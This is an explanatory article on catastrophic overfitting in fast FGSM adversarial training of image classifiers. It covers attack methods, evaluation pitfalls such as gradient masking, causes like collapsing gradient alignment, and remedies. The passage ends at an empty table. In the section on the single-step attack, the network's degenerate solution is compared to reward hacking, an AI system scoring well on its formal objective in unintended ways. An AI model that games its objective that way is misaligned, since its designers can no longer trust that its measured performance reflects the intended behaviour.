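# Catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training: causes and remedies

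## What is adversarial training, and why train against a single-step attack?

Adversarial training makes a neural network more resistant to small malicious changes to its inputs. An attack algorithm alters each training example to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered example. Running the attack takes most of the computation. The fastest version uses a single gradient step per example and cuts training time several-fold. However, it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network abruptly loses its resistance to stronger attacks partway through training while still resisting the single-step one.

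### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, misclassify an image by changing each pixel's value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A human viewer cannot see the difference.

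To study such attacks, researchers limit how much the input can change. The usual limit on a perturbation δ added to an input x is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is called the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry of δ, so the limit applies to each pixel value separately. With ε = 8/255, an attack can change each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget.

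Most experiments on catastrophic overfitting use one of five image collections:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has photographed digits from house fronts.
- Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with fewer classes and smaller pictures.
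- ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

A budget of 8/255 is customary on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where robustness is harder to obtain, 2/255 and 4/255 are common.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that objective:

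minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation of each example that most increases the loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed example. This formulation is appealing because a small inner maximum for an image guarantees that no perturbation within the budget fools the network on that image, whatever algorithm an attacker uses.

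Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that the problem is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an efficient exact method. Adversarial training therefore approximates the maximum with an attack. This weakens the guarantee, because low loss on the attacked examples proves only that this particular attack fails.

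### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues obtained a very cheap attack by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the input. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to x. Close to x,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each δᵢ occurs in one term only, and the ℓ∞ budget limits each δᵢ independently of the others. The maximisation therefore splits into n separate problems. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, and its value is then ε|gᵢ|. Putting the entries together gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

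δ = ε · sign(g), with a predicted loss increase of ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

For an input with two pixel values, a gradient of (0.3, −0.1) and ε = 8/255, FGSM moves the first value up and the second down, so δ = (8/255, −8/255). The predicted increase in the loss is 8/255 × (0.3 + 0.1), or about 0.0125. The size of a gradient entry affects the predicted increase but not the perturbation, since both values move by ε.

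The sum also explains why tiny changes to an image do so much harm. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). With the example's average gradient size of 0.2, the predicted increase would be about 19, although no single value moves further than before. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions to the sum cancel on average.

FGSM exactly maximises the linearised loss. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that it also maximises the real loss for logistic regression, because that loss depends on the input only through a linear score. Andriushchenko and Flammarion give a sufficient condition for this to hold in a deep network, which is that the gradient stays constant throughout the perturbation budget. If the gradient changes direction within that small region, the single step can produce a loss well below the maximum.

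### Several steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes with a turning gradient by taking short steps and recomputing the direction each time. For K steps of size α it runs as follows:

1. Set δ to zero, or to a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Replace δ by δ + α · sign(g).
4. Clip each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε, and x + δ to valid pixel values.
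5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are complete.

In the two-pixel example, a first PGD step of 2/255 gives δ = (2/255, −2/255). Suppose the gradient at that new point is (0.3, 0.2). The second step then increases both values, giving δ = (4/255, 0). FGSM would have moved the second value to −8/255 because it uses only the gradient at the starting point.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD solves the inner problem by starting it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and that a network robust to PGD would resist other such attacks too. The evidence supports PGD as a good approximation, but it doesn't rule out rare, worse perturbations that gradients do not lead to. For CIFAR-10 they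 trained with seven PGD steps of size 2/255 at ε = 8/255, and PGD training became the standard method.

### What each kind of training costs

A network update requires a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes gradients. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore estimates that K-step PGD training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as standard training.

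| Training method | Forward passes per weight update | Backward passes per weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 11 |
| "Free" | 1 | 1 |

Measured times roughly agree with the count. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) found that one-step training on CIFAR-10 took 2.3 times as long as standard training, and seven-step training took 7.4 times as long. They limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of its largest entry, which makes little difference to the computation required. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) timed 100 epochs (full passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 at 1,996 seconds for FGSM and 6,954 seconds for PGD. They do not state the number of PGD steps, so their times show the size of the saving but cannot be used to check the formula.

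The last row of the table is "free" training, the algorithm of Shafahi and colleagues. One backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the input, and "free" training uses both. It processes the same minibatch (the small group of images used for one weight update) m times in a row. On each replay, it uses one backward pass to update the weights and move the perturbation by a step of size ε, then clips the perturbation to the budget. The perturbation carries over to the next replay, and from the last replay to the next minibatch. To keep the total number of updates constant, the method divides the number of epochs by m.

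On CIFAR-10 in 2019, "free" training with m = 8 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for standard training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Its robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 46.8%, slightly above the 45.8% of the PGD-trained network. "Free" training did less well on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, it reached 31.8% under a 100-step attack, while a network trained with only two PGD steps reached 36.3% but took about three and a half times as long to train. "Free" training is also not always faster than FGSM training. Pan and Yao measured 1,979 seconds for "free" training, practically the same as for FGSM.

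These multiples matter most on large datasets. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first PGD training on ImageNet, which used a cluster of 53 workers with one GPU each. Shafahi and colleagues trained their ImageNet models in about two days on a single workstation with four GPUs. A method that needs less compute lets groups without a cluster work on the problem, and lets any group run more experiments or train larger networks on the same compute budget.

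### Measuring robustness

An attack can fail on an image even when an adversarial example exists within the budget. Robust accuracy measured with any practical attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. For example, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty.

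Evaluators tighten the bound by using more steps and by restarting the attack from new random points. An image counts as robust only if every run fails. Much of the literature on catastrophic overfitting reports results for PGD-50-10, which uses 50 steps and 10 restarts.

More attack steps do not help under gradient masking, where a network's gradients fail to point towards adversarial examples that exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes between defences whose design hides the gradient and networks that acquire misleading gradients through training. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 model whose output scores were so extreme that the gradient of its loss rounded to zero in almost every coordinate, leaving PGD without a useful direction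 to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions, and PGD then showed that the model was much less robust than it had appeared.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One increases the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other increases a loss that does not change when the output scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the network with modified images instead of using gradients, so masked gradients do not stop it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two, and the difference exceeded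 ten percentage points for 13 models.

Gradient masking has continued to make defences look stronger than they are, even since AutoAttack was introduced. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) traced a new defence's apparent robustness to a loss surface full of spikes, which two existing tests for gradient masking would have revealed. AutoAttack remains in wide use, including outside the study of robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, applies it to 1,024 validation images per model. It still finds failures that PGD misses. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, switching from 50-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from 46.3% to 44.3%, and that of the FGSM-trained network from 42.5% to 37.3%. A comparison based on PGD alone would therefore have understated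 how much less robust the network trained with the faster method, FGSM, was.

### Proposed, dismissed and revived

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014 and used it for training in the same paper. They trained a network on clean and FGSM-perturbed images of handwritten digits, and its error rate under FGSM, the same attack used in training, fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied single-step training to ImageNet and also tried stronger attacks. Their main model trained on a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At a budget of 16/255, it classified 73.9% of images correctly under that attack but only 1.5% under the multi-step version, barely better than an ordinary network's 0.7%. A model trained on standard FGSM was more accurate on attacked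 images (87.0%) than on clean ones (76.6%). They attributed this to "label leaking", in which the network can learn to infer the true label from the perturbation because FGSM uses that label to compute its step.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that FGSM training worked at small perturbation budgets, where the loss is close to linear, but produced no robustness to PGD at larger ones. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) argued that the single-step objective has a degenerate solution, in which the network lowers its training loss by making the attack produce weak perturbations, without becoming any harder to fool. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) also reported severe label leaking and gradient masking from one-step training on ImageNet. Most researchers came to regard FGSM training as ineffective and accepted the extra computation that PGD requires.

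*Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) added random noise to the input before computing the FGSM step, and borrowed learning-rate schedules and low-precision arithmetic from competitions in fast training. Its headline result was a CIFAR-10 network trained to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with 80 hours for the original PGD training. Much of that gap came from the borrowed techniques and from a different network. When all three methods used the same techniques, FGSM training took about 12 minutes and reached 46.1% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10, "free" training took 21 minutes and reached 46.2%, and seven-step PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%. Wong and colleagues called FGSM training as effective as PGD training, which fits the older published results better than their own PGD run. Still, FGSM training was more than five times as fast as PGD training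 and lost less than five points of robust accuracy, which was enough to revive the method. The paper also named catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it was why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed.

Both fast methods are still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses "free" training for its robust models. Pan and Yao's benchmark covers more than twenty fast methods, most of them modifications of FGSM training. *SORA* (2026) keeps plain FGSM training, which is known to be prone to collapse, as a baseline for judging how well other methods overcome the problem.

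## What happens when a model catastrophically overfits?

Catastrophic overfitting often takes only one epoch. The model loses its robustness to multi-step attacks, while its accuracy under the training attack rises sharply and its clean accuracy stays high. A researcher who tracks only clean accuracy and training loss will therefore think the run is going well.

### One collapse in numbers

In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded catastrophic overfitting in a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, which they trained on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. For more than twenty epochs, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the single FGSM step was finding perturbations almost as harmful as those from a multi-step search. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while test accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to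 86.7%. At the same time, gradient alignment, the agreement between loss gradients at nearby points, fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

Five runs with these settings averaged 85.2% accuracy on clean images and 0.02% under PGD-50-10, so the collapse did not depend on an unlucky random seed. The FGSM accuracy of 86.7% is close to the clean average, which means the attacked images had become about as easy to classify as unmodified ones.

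The timing depends on the training set-up. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) used a similar network and the same budget but a different learning-rate schedule, and their run collapsed at epoch 13. They observed that a collapsed network rarely recovers on its own. FGSM perturbations of about a fifth of the full length also fool it more often than full-length ones.

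Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also produced a collapse without FGSM by training on one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates how far each image is from the decision boundary and moves the image slightly farther than that. PGD accuracy again fell to zero, but the fall lasted from about epoch 36 to epoch 65. They therefore define catastrophic overfitting as a sudden rise in accuracy under whichever attack is used in training, together with a sudden fall under a stronger attack.

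### The name and the first remedy

Wong and colleagues, who named the failure, described it as a sudden drop to 0% PGD accuracy on the training data. They saw it when the training attack started from the unmodified image (zero initialisation), and when it started from random noise but took too large a step. Some learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs also made it more likely.

They proposed early stopping to save such runs. At the end of each epoch, they attacked one minibatch of training images with five PGD steps. If accuracy on that minibatch suddenly dropped, they stopped training and kept the network from before the collapse. The table lists their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by PGD-50-10.

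| Training run | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero initialisation | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.81 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

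Both collapsed networks have higher clean accuracy than the PGD-trained one, so choosing among the three by clean accuracy alone would select a network with no robustness.

Early stopping can recover much of a failed run's robustness, but it lowers clean accuracy by about 14 to 15 percentage points, so preventing the failure is better. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli attribute the poor result to insufficient training, and the times in the table fit that explanation. The stopped run with zero initialisation took 7.89 minutes instead of 12.37, so it missed roughly the last third of its schedule. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar result over five runs, where robust accuracy averaged 36.4% for early-stopped FGSM training and about 50% for ten-step PGD training. They also found that early stopping often reduced clean accuracy by a lot.

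### Earlier sightings

Researchers had seen parts of this pattern before it had a name. The label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues reported in 2016 is the same rise in FGSM accuracy. It vanished when they trained with attacks that did not use the true label, which fit their explanation. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to true labels. Its simpler explanation is that a step along the gradient can lower the loss of a network trained on one-step examples.

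Results from Kurakin and colleagues' main model also suggest that the label was not the root cause of the problem. With the label removed, the model showed no label leaking, but multi-step attacks still defeated it almost completely.

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2017 that the same network's gradients had become misleading. They attacked it with the single-step method used to train it, at a budget of 16/256. Perturbations computed from the network's own gradients made it misclassify 26.6% of test images. Perturbations computed on a different, undefended network raised the error to 36.3%, although an attacker normally does better with the target's own gradients. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised the error to 64.8%.

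They also tested the perturbations on another network, Inception v4. Perturbations from an ordinary network gave it an error rate of 39.2%, while those from the adversarially trained network gave only 31.1%. Inception v4 had no defence of its own, so the lower error rate means that the perturbations themselves had become weaker, as the argument about a degenerate solution predicts. These measurements were made on a finished network, so they cannot show whether it had been robust earlier in training.

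Two works from 2020 supplied the timing. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that FGSM and PGD raise the loss by similar amounts early in single-step training, and that a large gap opens later. Under PGD training, the gap was small at both the start and the end. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, tracked the strength of the training attack through the ratio

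R = (loss on attacked images) / (loss on the same images without the attack)

An effective attack gives R > 1. During FGSM training on MNIST handwritten digits, R rose at first, then fell quickly, dropping below 1 after about 2,000 weight updates. From then on, the attack made the images easier to classify. During PGD training, R rose and then levelled off.

Vivek and Babu also kept a fixed set of validation images that they had perturbed using a separate, normally trained network, so the network in training could not influence the perturbations. The loss of the network in training on these images began to rise just as R began to fall, so they concluded that it was overfitting to its own single-step examples.

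### Dropout scheduling

Since Vivek and Babu saw the problem as overfitting, they tried dropout, a standard remedy. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training update, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Designers usually place it only after the fully connected layers near the output, but this did not make FGSM training robust. Vivek and Babu instead placed it after every non-linear layer, including the convolutional ones. This helped, but too much dropout lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and the right amount depended on the network.

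They therefore started with a high dropout probability P and reduced it steadily. At update t of T, the probability is

p = max(0, P · (1 − t / (rT)))

where r is the fraction of training after which dropout ends. For CIFAR-10 they set both P and r to 0.5. Dropout then starts at 0.5, is down to 0.25 a quarter of the way through training, and stays at zero from the halfway point.

| Training on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under seven-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
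|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.04% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 159 |
| FGSM with scheduled dropout | 82.01% | 51.99% | 45.66% | 187 |
| PGD | 85.70% | 53.96% | 47.23% | 820 |

With the schedule, FGSM training came within two points of PGD training and took less than a quarter of the time per epoch. On MNIST, the schedule raised accuracy against PGD attacks from 0.17% to 88.51%, compared with 92.08% for PGD training.

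The remedy may not work in general. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli point out that Vivek and Babu tested it only at small budgets, and that dropout after every layer may cause underfitting. Tramèr and colleagues had also tried dropout on MNIST and found that it sometimes helped when applied to the input image but not to intermediate layers. This is hard to reconcile with Vivek and Babu's results, though the two groups may have used different networks and dropout rates. The CIFAR-10 schedule may also turn dropout off too early, since it would already have done so by the time Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network collapsed, in the last quarter of its 30 epochs.

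### How it differs from other kinds of overfitting

Testing a network on held-out images reveals ordinary overfitting, because the network does worse on them than on its training images, but it doesn't reveal catastrophic overfitting if the evaluator attacks those images with FGSM. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw FGSM accuracy jump on both training and test images. The network has overfitted to FGSM itself, so the evaluator needs a different attack to detect the problem.

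Robust overfitting is easy to confuse with catastrophic overfitting because it also lowers accuracy under PGD during adversarial training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) described it in networks trained with PGD. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Meanwhile, the loss on attacked training images kept falling, which means the network was still learning to resist PGD on those images, but less of that resistance carried over to new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, PGD accuracy falls to around zero on the training images as well.

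Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting can each occur without the other. The PGD-trained network of Rice and colleagues showed robust overfitting but still classified nearly half of its test images correctly under PGD attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion varied the length of FGSM training while using GradAlign, a penalty that keeps gradient alignment high, to prevent collapse. The networks did not collapse even with 200 epochs of training, but longer training made them slightly less robust on test images and slightly more accurate on clean ones. A method that prevents catastrophic overfitting therefore may not prevent robust overfitting, and a slow decline in test robustness does not mean that the method has stopped preventing collapse.

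Rice and colleagues found that FGSM training is also prone to robust overfitting, so both kinds of overfitting can occur in a single run. How fast robust accuracy declines and the accuracy on attacked training images help tell them apart.

### What to log during training

The most direct way to detect catastrophic overfitting is to measure accuracy under a short PGD attack. Wong and colleagues run five PGD steps on one minibatch, which adds less than 1% to the computation of a CIFAR-10 epoch at their batch size of 128. With 128 images, the estimate has a standard error of about four percentage points when the true accuracy is 40%, which is too imprecise to track robust overfitting but precise enough to detect a fall to zero. Running the check on training images also helps distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, because robust overfitting does not lower accuracy on those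 images.

Recording accuracy under the training attack takes almost no extra computation, because FGSM training already computes the network's outputs on those images. A sudden jump is a warning sign, especially if it takes FGSM accuracy above clean accuracy. Vivek and Babu's ratio R gives similar information but requires one extra forward pass on the clean images. A value below 1 means the attack has stopped working. Neither signal can replace the PGD check, since a network can lack multi-step robustness without any label leaking, as Kurakin and colleagues' main model did.

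The ratio of PGD loss to FGSM loss shows how much weaker the single-step FGSM attack is than PGD. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18, the ratio stayed at or below 1.05 until the collapse. In their much smaller network with one convolutional layer, the PGD loss grew about tenfold during a collapse while the FGSM loss fell.

Fast training often uses half-precision arithmetic, which can make a network look more robust than it is because rounding distorts the attack's gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore trained in half precision but ran their robustness tests in single precision. Saving the weights after every epoch is also useful because a collapse can take less than an epoch. If a check at the end of an epoch shows that the network has already lost its robustness, the researcher can keep the previous checkpoint.

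## Why does the single-step attack stop finding adversarial examples?

FGSM assumes the loss is nearly linear around each image, so it works only while that holds. During catastrophic overfitting, the loss becomes sharply curved within the perturbation budget. The full FGSM step then lands at a point where the loss is low, although other perturbations within the budget still fool the network. Training on the points FGSM finds does not make the network resist those other perturbations.

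### A one-dimensional example

A full FGSM step reaches the largest loss within the budget as long as the entries of the gradient change only in size and not in sign, because moving each pixel value further in its chosen direction then keeps raising the loss. The attack can fail once the loss curves so much that it starts to fall before the step is complete.

Consider an input with a single value. Let d be the perturbation in units of ε, so that d = 1 is the full step, and suppose that between d = 0 and d = 1 the perturbation raises the loss by

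4d(1 − d)

The slope of this curve is 4(1 − 2d), which equals 4 at the clean input. FGSM therefore takes the full step in the positive direction and predicts that the loss will rise by 4.

| Perturbation d | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted increase, 4d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Actual increase, 4d(1 − d) | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

At the end of the full step (d = 1), the loss is the same as on the clean input. The maximum is at d = 0.5, where the slope changes sign. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches it in two steps and stays there because the slope is zero. FGSM training uses only the loss at d = 1, so the network can keep the peak at d = 0.5, or even raise it, without increasing the training loss.

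A network with such a loss is an example of the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017. They compared it to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

The single-step attack was weaker against the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step examples than against an ordinary network of the same design. On average, it reached 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the adversarially trained network, compared with 19% on the ordinary one. The attack failed because the gradient at the image was a poor guide to the loss further away. The loss had not become flat, since the average gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17 compared with 0.10).

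### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured local linearity by comparing the loss gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

The average runs over examples x and over random noise η, whose entries are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. The cosine of two vectors u and v is u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). For example, the cosine of the gradients (0.3, −0.1) and (0.3, 0.2) is 0.07 / (0.316 × 0.361), or about 0.61.

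If the loss is exactly linear within the budget, the two gradients are identical and the alignment is 1. An alignment near 0 means they are almost perpendicular, so the gradient at the image gives little information about the gradient elsewhere. The measure does not depend on the gradients' lengths, and computing it takes only two gradients per image instead of an iterative search for the worst point.

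In the collapsing ResNet-18, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell in the same way, so the single step no longer moved in a similar direction to the multi-step attack. Under PGD training, alignment also declined, but gradually.

Measurements taken once per epoch cannot show whether the curvature comes before the loss of robustness. *SORA* reports more frequent measurements from an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, where gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. This order is consistent with curvature causing the attack to fail, but does not prove it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports that the cosine between the training attack and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 batches, after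 which the network was effectively training on clean images.

### A single filter can cause the failure

Deep networks have so many parts that it is hard to see where the curvature comes from, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a small network with one convolutional layer of four filters, followed by one fully connected layer. Each filter is a grid of weights covering 3 × 3 pixels that slides over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The network then replaces negative sums with zero, so a filter is active only where its sum is positive.

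When trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10/255, this network collapsed around epoch 6 in the same way as the ResNet. One of the four filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours. The standard Laplace filter multiplies the centre pixel by 4 and each of its four nearest neighbours by −1, so its output is zero on a patch of uniform colour. If the centre pixel then goes up by 10/255 and the four neighbours go down by 10/255, the output rises to 80/255. The filter therefore responds weakly to smooth areas of a picture and strongly to noise.

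For a network with one filter, they derived a formula that shows how this sensitivity destroys gradient alignment:

cosine = Σ uᵢ² aᵢ bᵢ / √( Σ uᵢ² aᵢ × Σ uᵢ² bᵢ )

Here uᵢ is the weight that connects position i to the network's output, aᵢ is 1 if the filter is active at position i on the clean image and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is the same for the noisy image. On clean images, the output of the Laplace-like filter was mostly negative, so few positions were active. Random noise within the budget activated nearly half of the positions. Suppose 1,000 positions have equal weights, and 20 of them are active on the clean image and 500 on the noisy one. Even if all 20 stay active, the cosine is only 20 / √(20 × 500) = 0.2.

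Setting the Laplace-like filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse. Removing this one component restored most of the linearity, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The other three filters hardly reacted to noise. The Laplace-like filter kept its shape until the end of training, while its weights and those connecting it to the output grew much larger than the rest.

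The experiment shows that catastrophic overfitting does not require a deep network or a very large number of parameters. However, one bad filter may not be the usual cause. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the failure in deep networks, where many small changes may combine to produce the curvature.

### Why FGSM training works at first

Networks do not start training in this state. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved a lemma about single-layer convolutional networks whose weights still have their random initial values. It assumes normally distributed weights, no bias terms and image patches with random pixel values between 0 and 1. As the numbers of filters and patches grow without limit,

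gradient alignment ≥ max{ 1 − √2 × √( average of exp(−s² / ε²) ), 0.5 }

where s is a filter's output on a patch after scaling the filter's weights to length 1, and the average is over random filters and patches.

The proof depends on how often noise switches a filter off. With many independent random filters, the products of different filters cancel out on average. Gradient alignment is then the share of active outputs that stay active after the noise, with larger filters counting for more. The noise is symmetric, so it pushes an output up as often as down, and at least half of the active outputs stay active. Gradient alignment is therefore at least 0.5 for any ε.

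For small budgets, the other part of the bound is much higher. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely a sum of independent random numbers is to stray far from its average. It implies that the probability of switching off an output s is at most exp(−s² / 2ε²), where ε is the budget. With ε = 8/255, this limit is about 28% for an output of 0.05 but less than one in a hundred million for an output of 0.2, so only outputs already close to zero are likely to switch off. For the four-filter network's patch size and budgets up to about 25/255, the alignment and its lower bounds were all between 0.7 and 1.

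FGSM training works at first because the initial alignment is high. The single step nearly maximises the loss at the start, so the network trains on strong adversarial examples and becomes more robust. The lemma covers only one layer, but the ResNet-18 began training with a measured alignment of 0.85, which suggests that the same holds in deeper networks.

Training can then move the weights to values that no longer meet the lemma's conditions. The weights of a Laplace filter add up to zero and neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the filter's output is close to zero over much of an image. Small noise can change the sign of these outputs. The lemma does not establish whether or when training will produce such a filter.

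### Distorted decision boundaries

In the one-dimensional example, the loss peaks halfway along the FGSM step. If the peak is high enough, the network classifies the image correctly both before the attack and after the full step, but not in between. Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found this pattern in collapsed networks and named it decision boundary distortion. They measured it by testing 100 step lengths along the attack direction for each image:

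distortion = (images that the network classifies correctly at both ends of the step but misclassifies somewhere between) / (images that it classifies correctly at both ends)

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255, using FGSM with a random start. Distortion appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under seven-step PGD fell sharply. It disappeared around epoch 45, and robustness returned at once. After epoch 72, distortion came back and the network never recovered. Networks trained with two multi-step methods showed no distortion. Distortion and vulnerability appeared, disappeared and returned together, so the link between them is unlikely to be a coincidence, but this timing does not show which causes the other.

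Other measurements support this explanation. During the collapse at epoch 71, the perturbations that PGD found became smaller on average, and the squared length of the gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value. Kim and colleagues also measured the actual increase in loss minus the increase that FGSM predicts. The average difference became clearly negative during catastrophic overfitting, as in the one-dimensional example, where it is 0 − 4 = −4. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) describes a collapsed network whose loss was highest in the middle of the budget.

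The loss curve can also bend more than once. *SORA* tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths, including steps in the reverse direction, which should lower the loss if the loss is linear. Accuracy dropped sharply at a forward step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. In the reverse direction, it stayed high at 2/255 and dropped at 6/255.

Kim and colleagues concluded that the problem with single-step training was the fixed length of the perturbation, not its direction. A more detailed record by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli makes this doubtful for plain FGSM. They restarted a run just before its collapse and tested it batch by batch. Between batches 140 and 392, PGD accuracy fell to zero, while accuracy rose for FGSM steps of every length they tried. No step length was effective at that stage, so choosing a better one would not have fixed the attack. Steps of 20% of the full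 length started to fool the network only after batch 392, so in that run the distorted boundary formed after the network had lost its robustness.

### Testing intermediate steps

Kim and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method, stable single-step adversarial training (SSAT). For each image, it works as follows:

1. Compute a single-step perturbation δ from a random start.
2. Divide δ into c equal parts and classify the image at each of the resulting points.
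3. Train on the nearest point that the network misclassifies, or on the full step if it classifies every point correctly.

With c = 3, the method would test the one-dimensional example at d = 1/3, 2/3 and 1, where the loss rises by 0.89, 0.89 and 0. If a rise of 0.8 is enough to cause a mistake, the network trains on d = 1/3, so the training loss now includes the hidden peak. If the network already misclassifies the clean image, it trains on that image instead.

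SSAT uses smaller perturbations early in training, when the network makes many mistakes, and larger ones later. To test whether the smaller average size explained its success, Kim and colleagues trained a network with ordinary random-start FGSM, matching SSAT's average perturbation size in every epoch. This training still led to catastrophic overfitting, so SSAT's success depended on choosing the size separately for each image.

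The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 after 200 epochs, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-50-10 | Under AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
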